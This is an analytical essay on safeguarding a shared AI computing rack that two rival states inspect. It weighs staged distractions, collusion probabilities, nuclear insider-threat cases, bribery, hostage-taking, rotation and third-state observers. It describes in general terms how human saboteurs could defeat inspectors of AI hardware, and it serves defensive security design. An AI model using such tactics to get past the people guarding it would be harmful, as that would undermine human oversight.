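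A and B need instruments and records to check such parts, because closer visual inspection is not enough. They can compare X-ray images, read the stored settings of each memory module, and check processors against the approved chip IDs. But a host that controls the instruments can rig them, as the hosts did in the FT-34 warhead exercise.

The watcher therefore has the more limited but still useful task of making sure that only approved parts enter the tray and that nobody adds anything to them. This depends more on seeing the technician's hands, sleeves and tools throughout the work than on recognising every possible device at the end.

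### Staged distractions

A saboteur may try to distract an attentive watcher. The swab experiment suggests this might take little effort, since a simple counting task was enough to make observers miss an object in plain view. None of the studies tested someone deliberately misleading the observer, so they may understate what a practised deceiver could do.

Alarms are the crudest method. A fire bell gives both technicians a good reason to look away and perhaps to leave, but it is conspicuous, and both states would suspect the rack afterwards. A more patient host might trigger small false alarms every night for a month. The guards might well have stopped taking alarms seriously by the time a real one sounded, so each state would need to record and investigate even trivial ones.

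Illness puts more pressure on the watcher. If A's technician slumps over the open tray, B's technician will naturally look at the person's face and call for help, while A's technician could still have a hand inside the tray. The rule for a real injury works here too. B's technician helps at once, and both states treat the rack as suspect afterwards.

Arguments over procedure are probably the most dangerous distraction because they look like part of the job. A's technician might say that the manual gives the wrong order for two cables. B's technician then looks down to find the paragraph and think of a reply while the other technician's hands are still in the tray. The visit would look normal in the log because nobody left the room and no alarm sounded.

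One rule covers all three. Whenever anything interrupts the written procedure, the working technician takes both hands out of the tray, shows them and steps back before anyone deals with the interruption. B's technician can then read the manual without having to watch at the same time. An honest technician loses only a few seconds. If the working technician doesn't step back, the pair records an observation gap, so B has something definite to report about someone who keeps reaching into the tray during arguments.

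The watcher should also control the pace of the work. If A's technician performs three steps quickly and describes them afterwards, B's technician ends up checking the description instead of the steps. B's technician should call out each step and wait until it is complete before calling the next.

### Better watching and the secrets it exposes

Replacing ordinary guards with trained technicians would do the most to help people understand what they see. The technicians should practise on a dummy rack with real interposers, miniature ones and harmless decoys, and learn after every attempt what they missed. Practice might also counter the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In one of the experiments that Klein and Feltmate review, people reported targets more often when targets were more common, but they also raised more false alarms. Practice equipment should be kept away from the working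 rack so that a saboteur can't pass off a real device as part of an exercise.

This training teaches people how to attack the rack. A and B can't keep people with such knowledge out of the pair, as American nuclear rules do, but they can limit the risk by training together only on published attacks. Each state can add private lessons for its own technicians, but if B's technician suddenly asks to inspect one obscure connector, A may learn which attack B knows about or fears. B could hide its interest by always asking for the same inspection of several other connectors too.

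Shorter sittings would take more time but expose almost nothing. The pair could open one tray, work for half an hour, close it and rest for half an hour. With 18 trays and 17 breaks, the full inspection would take 17.5 hours instead of nine, or more than two working days. Shorter breaks might be enough. A second pair would speed up the inspection but bring more people to the hardware. Both technicians should rest at the same time with the rack locked, because changing watchers during the work could create a gap in observation.

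The watcher should not handle tools, keep the log or help with lifting. A third person could fetch parts and keep the log, but might also tamper with the hardware or cause a distraction. For most repairs, it would be simpler to pause the work whenever the watcher has to write something down. The two technicians can swap roles between visits so that both stay familiar with the hardware. The watcher learns no more about the tray than any second technician would.

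Reference photographs would help people notice changes that are hard to spot from memory, such as a module standing two millimetres higher than it did last month. The pictures need fixed angles and lighting, and a ruler in the frame. Bright markings on approved parts could make an unapproved one stand out, much as the cones at Minot once did, though a careful attacker would copy the markings. The boards are commercial products, so photographs of them reveal little about A's weights or B's questions. Close-ups of the seals could help someone counterfeit them, so each state should keep the detailed pictures of its own seals.

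Recordings would let specialists in both capitals review the work without a colleague arguing beside them. Hults and colleagues suggest a second review by people with different expectations, and each capital could ask one specialist to watch the hands and another to compare the parts. An hour's work filmed by two cameras would take one reviewer four hours to watch at half speed, which ought to be split into eight sittings. A and B should wait for both reviews before sending their secrets back to the rack, because a problem found a week later would be found too late to protect those secrets.

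The recordings would leave the site and could carry hidden information with them. The risk is lower during a repair than during a test because the rack has already erased its secrets and lost power. But the video could still show the positions of sensors or a technician entering a code. A and B could keep keypads out of the picture and inspect the files together before releasing two identical copies. They should also have the technician at the rack sign a separate account before reviewers in either capital report their findings. Otherwise the watcher might relax, believing a reviewer will catch anything the watcher misses, while the reviewer assumes the person in the room had the better view.

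## Does pairing rival nationals prevent collusion?

A technician who recognises a wrong act may still keep quiet for money, out of fear or friendship, or on a superior's orders. A two-person rule assumes that two people will seldom do this together. That assumption is reasonable for two well-chosen colleagues, but the reasoning is different when the two answer to rival states.

### Two colleagues from one state

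Suppose two of A's technicians guard A's model by themselves, and each has a probability p of helping a thief, willingly or under threat. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both would help is p². When p is 1 per cent, p² is 0.01 per cent, so the second technician makes theft a hundred times less likely.

Colleagues' failures are seldom independent, though. The same pay cut may tempt both, the same boss may put pressure on both, or one may recruit the other. The correlation r measures this. It is 0 if the two risks are independent and 1 if both technicians always fail together. For two people with the same p:

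chance that both would help = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 1 per cent and r at 0.1:

0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109, or about 0.11 per cent

This is eleven times the figure for independent technicians. Once one technician has turned, the chance that the other has turned too is about 11 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Nearly all of the joint risk comes from the correlation, so halving p through better screening would only about halve that risk. If the technicians were independent, it would cut the risk to a quarter.

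The 1 per cent is invented, and the true figure would depend on how long the technicians serve. Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) reports political scientist Scott Sagan's view that betrayal by an insider is unlikely on any given day but very likely over time. If the risk were 1 per cent per year, it would reach nearly 10 per cent for a technician who served ten years.

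### One guard against each attack

If B decides to steal A's weights, it can order its own technician to help. Only A's technician then stands in the way, and the protection falls from p² to p. Likewise, only B's technician can stop A from reading B's questions or altering the test, so a mixed pair provides just one guard against either side.

| People at the open rack | Chance that nobody stops B from stealing the weights | Chance that nobody stops A from cheating on the test |
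|---|---|---|
| Two from A | 0.01% if independent, 0.11% if r = 0.1 | No protection |
| One from each state | 1% | 1% |
| Two from each state | 0.01% if independent, 0.11% if r = 0.1 | 0.01% if independent, 0.11% if r = 0.1 |

The table is based on the assumptions that the state in question has already decided to cheat and that an honest technician notices everything. Research on attention makes the second assumption doubtful. Under these assumptions, A would be about nine times safer with two of its own technicians, even correlated ones, than with a mixed pair, but B could never accept that arrangement.

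A mixed pair still protects against outsiders. A criminal gang or a fourth state that wanted the weights would have to win over both technicians, who have different employers, different languages and perhaps little liking for each other. The correlation between one technician being corrupted and the other being corrupted should therefore be low, which keeps the chance of corrupting both close to the square of the chance of corrupting one.

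The 1 per cent figure may be too optimistic against the rival state, because it is based on the assumption that a technician's weakness is a matter of chance. B's intelligence service would study A's technicians and target whichever looked most vulnerable.

### What insiders have done together

Many nuclear security systems plan for only one dishonest insider. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe a survey of security experts from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Most considered a single insider a highly credible threat. None said the same of several insiders working together, and only a few considered that threat even "somewhat credible".

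Yet conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in a database that Bunn and Sagan cite, which gives a rough check on the invented correlation. With p at 1 per cent and r at 0.1, both members would be corrupt in about 6 per cent of the pairs that had at least one corrupt member. If colleagues were independent, the figure would be 0.5 per cent. A correlation of 0.1 therefore doesn't look too high, although the database counts crimes rather than pairs of guards. A two-person rule may also raise the correlation, because it gives a thief who would otherwise have acted alone a reason to find a partner.

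In the most alarming nuclear case, in 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. The evidence is thin. Russia's security service publicized the case and claimed credit for stopping the theft, and the material was identified only in Bunn's later interview with a Russian official.

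*A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, a paper by Camp and Williams from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, gives more detail on two other Russian cases. At the Elektrokhimpribor plant, the director of stable isotope production recruited eight employees, including engineers, chemists, technicians and finance staff. They drew off 5 to 10 per cent of an isotope solution to sell and replaced it with distilled water. Other workers knew but kept quiet, reasoning that "there was no other way ... to make money" after the Soviet collapse had cut their pay. Investigators became suspicious when members of the group acquired houses and cars they could not have afforded on their salaries.

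In the second case, the director of a radioisotope factory at Mayak ordered his staff to falsify customs forms so that one radioactive isotope would pass for another. Customs officers caught the fraud because the radiation from the shipments did not match the paperwork.

A boss led both schemes, and a mixed pair protects well against that. A's site manager can tell A's technician to sign a false log but has no such power over B's technician. The outsiders at Mayak's border gave similar protection by measuring the shipments themselves. These two cases come from only seven that are public, so they show how such plots work but not how common they are.

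### Opposed orders and shared interests

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) reports an experiment in which people behaved worse in pairs than alone. Weisel and Shalvi point out that pairs might be expected to behave better, because a partner can observe a lie and people may not want to force someone else to become an accomplice. In the experiment, player A rolled a die in private and reported the number to player B, who then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

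Honest rolls match one time in six, or about 17 per cent. Weisel and Shalvi say pairs reported matches 489 per cent more often than this, which would literally mean in 98 per cent of rounds. They seem more likely to have meant 489 per cent of the honest rate, which is about 81 per cent of rounds. Pairs also reported matches 48 per cent more often than people who rolled and reported alone. If the 81 per cent figure is right, people working alone reported matches about 55 per cent of the time, which means much of the lying didn't depend on having a partner.

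Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the main condition of *The collaborative roots of corruption* in a replication with the same title. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that they found a similar pattern but a smaller effect, which they attributed partly to differences between the participants. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, in which schoolchildren rolled dice for stickers, also found more cheating when the children benefited together.

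Weisel and Shalvi's most important result for a mixed pair is that brazen lying fell when the two players no longer gained from the same lie. It made almost no difference whose reward changed, even though player B had the final say on whether the numbers matched. This supports pairing rivals, because a theft that benefits one technician should harm the other.

A bribe removes that advantage. If B pays A's technician enough, both members of the pair gain from the theft, as in the version of the game that produced the most lying. A can forbid its technicians to take bribes, but may not be able to detect a payment into a foreign account.

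The games are a poor guide to espionage. The players could not see each other, had only a few euros at stake, and did not risk prison. A state's agent has training, orders and a government that may reward success, while a guard who sells secrets risks a conviction for treason. Some of these differences make betrayal more likely and others make it less likely, so nobody can convert the share of false dice reports into a value for p.

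The games are much more like a more ordinary kind of collusion. Suppose both technicians turn away from an open tray for a minute to deal with a jammed lifting table. They should report an observation gap, but that would lead to about two days of delay and awkward questions from both governments. If neither reports it, both go home on time. As in the dice games, both gain from the same small lie, and only they know the truth.

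A and B can weaken the technicians' shared interest in hiding lapses by letting them report honest ones without punishment. The states' own cameras also help, because technicians have little to gain by hiding a gap they know someone in the capital will see anyway.

Guards may also cheat together on the exercises meant to test them. Bunn and Sagan write that managers of the private guard force at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target, and put their best-prepared people on duty. Several participants said that defenders had disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear so that hits would never register. Until 2003 the force earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

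A and B plan to test their own pairs of guards in rehearsals on a dummy rack. Both teams want to pass, so the rivals share an interest here. Specialists from the two capitals should therefore choose which devices to plant and when to hold the rehearsals, and tell nobody at the site.

### Friendship, recruitment and threats

Rival technicians could grow close during long postings. *Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* describes the choice to cheat together as a conflict between being honest and building a relationship of mutual favours. Two technicians who share night shifts at an isolated site for a year are likely to start doing each other favours. The first favour might be leaving a late arrival out of the log. If B's technician then tells B's intelligence service about it, the service could use it to pressure A's technician, who would have to admit to the false record to report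 the approach.

Pairing rival nationals also gives anyone who wants to sell secrets easy access to a potential buyer. Camp and Williams compared ten espionage cases from 1941 to 2001. Most of the spies decided on their own to volunteer, and seven of the ten acted for money. For some, such as the American spies Aldrich Ames and Jim Nicholson, the decision followed a divorce. Counterintelligence professionals helped choose the cases for their lessons, so the proportions may not hold for spies in general. A volunteer normally has to find a way to contact a foreign service without being noticed. At the shared rack, a disgruntled technician from A could do this by speaking quietly to their counterpart from the rival country.

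Watching for sudden wealth would catch only some of these people. Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 because he wanted a new stove and refrigerator.

Colleagues are often well placed to notice trouble early. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or co-worker, but their employers ignored the signs. In a mixed pair, this safeguard may instead help the rival government. B's technician sees more of A's technician than anyone else does, so may be the first to notice a drinking problem or debts, and may tell B's government rather than A's.

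A would therefore want a second A employee on site who knows A's technician well. It would also want technicians to report every approach from the other side. If the posting pays well and A sends home anyone who reports an approach, technicians will learn not to report them. A probably still needs to replace a technician who reports one, as a precaution, but it could guarantee that person's pay and an equally good job.

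Threats can defeat a two-person rule even if neither person is corrupt. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves went to two managers' homes dressed as policemen, took the families hostage and forced the managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was cleared, so even criminal investigators may have trouble telling a victim from an accomplice.

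Pairing rivals would not have stopped this, because the thieves pressured each keyholder separately. The host of a shared site could do so even more easily, since the other state's technicians live in its territory. If B hosts, A could keep its technicians' families in A and agree on a harmless-sounding phrase that each technician can use to signal a threat. Officials in A's capital, who have to resend the weights after every repair, would withhold them if a technician used the phrase.

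### A second person from each state

With two technicians from each state at the open rack, B would have to recruit both of A's to steal the weights. This restores the squared term for both states, if A's second technician watches the first as closely as he watches B's people. If one of A's technicians watches B's people while the other keeps the log, A again depends on a single guard.

Doubling the site's staff of roughly 14 would take about 28 people. The people outside the room have no keys, and the sensors in the cage could wipe the rack even if a guard ignored a break-in, so A and B could double only the four specialists who enter the cage, for a total of about 18. The cage opens about 22 times a year, so the extra specialists might travel in for those visits, though a closed border could then keep the rack shut.

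Larger teams have drawbacks. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that more nuclear security forces may produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, sets out Sagan's three reasons:

- "Common-mode error", when one cause makes several safeguards fail together, or an added guard damages the whole system.
- "Social shirking", when each guard leaves the work to the others.
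- "Overcompensation", when people feel so well protected that they take greater risks.

Ghaffarzadegan then simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three. Such a simulation shows that the reasoning is consistent, but it can't show whether four technicians at a rack would do worse than two.

The killing of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 shows that an added guard can be the attacker. After the army stormed the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, her officials responded to death threats by adding guards. She refused to move Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. On 31 October, two of them shot her. One was her favourite bodyguard, and the other had recently joined the team.

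Both of A's technicians could also be compromised through A's assignments office. If B recruits the official who chooses them, that official can send two who already work for B. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of this would be ten times the 0.01 per cent chance that two independent technicians would both be compromised. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst convicted of espionage in 2001, worked in counterintelligence and searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. A could reduce the risk of both technicians being compromised together by taking them from separate organisations, such as the company that built the model and a government laboratory, and having different people vet them.

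A cheaper option is to rely on the specialists in A's capital who review the recordings before A sends its weights back. B's technician and a corrupt partner from A would have to fool them as well. If the reviewers caught half of what the pair let through, A's risk would fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A second honest technician at the rack would catch much more than the reviewers, because cameras miss what someone's hands hide. The extra people are probably worth having whenever a tray is open, but hard to justify when the pair is only checking seals.

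### Rotation and random pairing

Rotation replaces technicians before friendships grow or a recruiter makes progress, but it also gives the other side more people to recruit. Suppose A keeps one technician at the site at a time for five years. If A rotates them yearly instead of leaving one in place, B can approach five people rather than one. If each has a 1 per cent chance of arriving open to an offer, the chance that at least one is open rises from 1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. Rotation therefore helps only if time in the post adds more risk than each newcomer brings. This seems plausible, given the favours and small lies that a shared posting invites, but nobody has measured it at such a site.

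Warnings about people can also get lost when they are transferred. Before the US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombers. Bunn and Sagan explain that the army kept detailed personal files only at each base and destroyed them when an officer moved on. The formal evaluations that followed him were all positive. His superiors also had an incentive to pass him on to the next base, a practice known as "packaged for export". A and B would each need a record that follows a technician from post to post, and a rule against using transfers to get rid of technicians who raise doubts.

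Random pairing is meant to stop people from arranging to work together. On a panel recorded by CISAC (2017), a security research centre at Stanford, Sagan said that Gandhi's two bodyguards were cousins who "conspired to be put together on a detail". If the guards' names had been drawn by lot shortly before each shift, the two would have had to wait to be paired by chance.

For A and B, a draw offers less protection against a state. Any of B's technicians will obey B's orders, so B needs only the one A technician it has recruited to come up. If A has four specialists and sends one to each visit, that person has a 1 in 4 chance each time:

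1 − (3/4)^22 ≈ 0.998

The recruited technician will almost certainly be on duty at least once in a year's 22 visits. If A sent two technicians to each visit, B would have to recruit two of the four, and that pair would have a 1 in 6 chance of being on duty together at any one visit, but about a 98 per cent chance over the year. The draw mainly stops B from choosing the day, which is still useful because the attack may depend on a device, a spare part or a staged alarm being ready.

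The draw has to be fair. Each state could seal a number in an envelope. The two states could then open the envelopes together and use the sum to pick names from two numbered lists, so that neither could fix the result alone.

### Observers from a third state

One observer from a third state could, in principle, protect both sides, with three people at the rack instead of four. B would have to win over both the observer and A's technician to steal the weights, and A would have to win over both the observer and B's technician to falsify the test.

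With r at 0.1, A's second technician would fail in about 11 per cent of the cases in which the first had failed. An observer whose honesty did not depend on A's technician would therefore do better than a second technician as long as the observer's chance of failure was below about 11 per cent. Even an observer with a 5 per cent chance of taking a bribe would reduce A's risk from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

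The observer's independence is hard to secure. Both intelligence services would have reason to recruit the observer, and a service that had already recruited A's technician would try the observer next. It could also pressure the observer's government through trade or loans. The observer would have to understand the hardware well enough to recognise a wrong act, and any state with such experts might want a copy of the weights. Treaties between two states have rarely used outside inspectors, so A and B might find it hard to agree on which country should supply the observer.

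If countries A and B added an observer, the observer should be able to stop the work but should hold no key. A biased observer could delay it but not open the rack. If the observer secretly worked for B, A would still be protected by its own technician, provided that the technician did not relax because someone else was watching.

Cankaya suggests a looser version of this idea, in which the side under inspection could guard against a rival corrupting inspectors by requiring teams of "people with diverse backgrounds, keeping watch on each other". MIRI also mentions multinational guards. Neither explains how to choose such a team. Different nationalities alone would not be enough, because three observers from three countries could all depend on the same contractor for their jobs or the same host for their visas. A and B would do better to check who could dismiss, pay, threaten or deport each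 member, and to make sure that no single person or government has such power over all of them.
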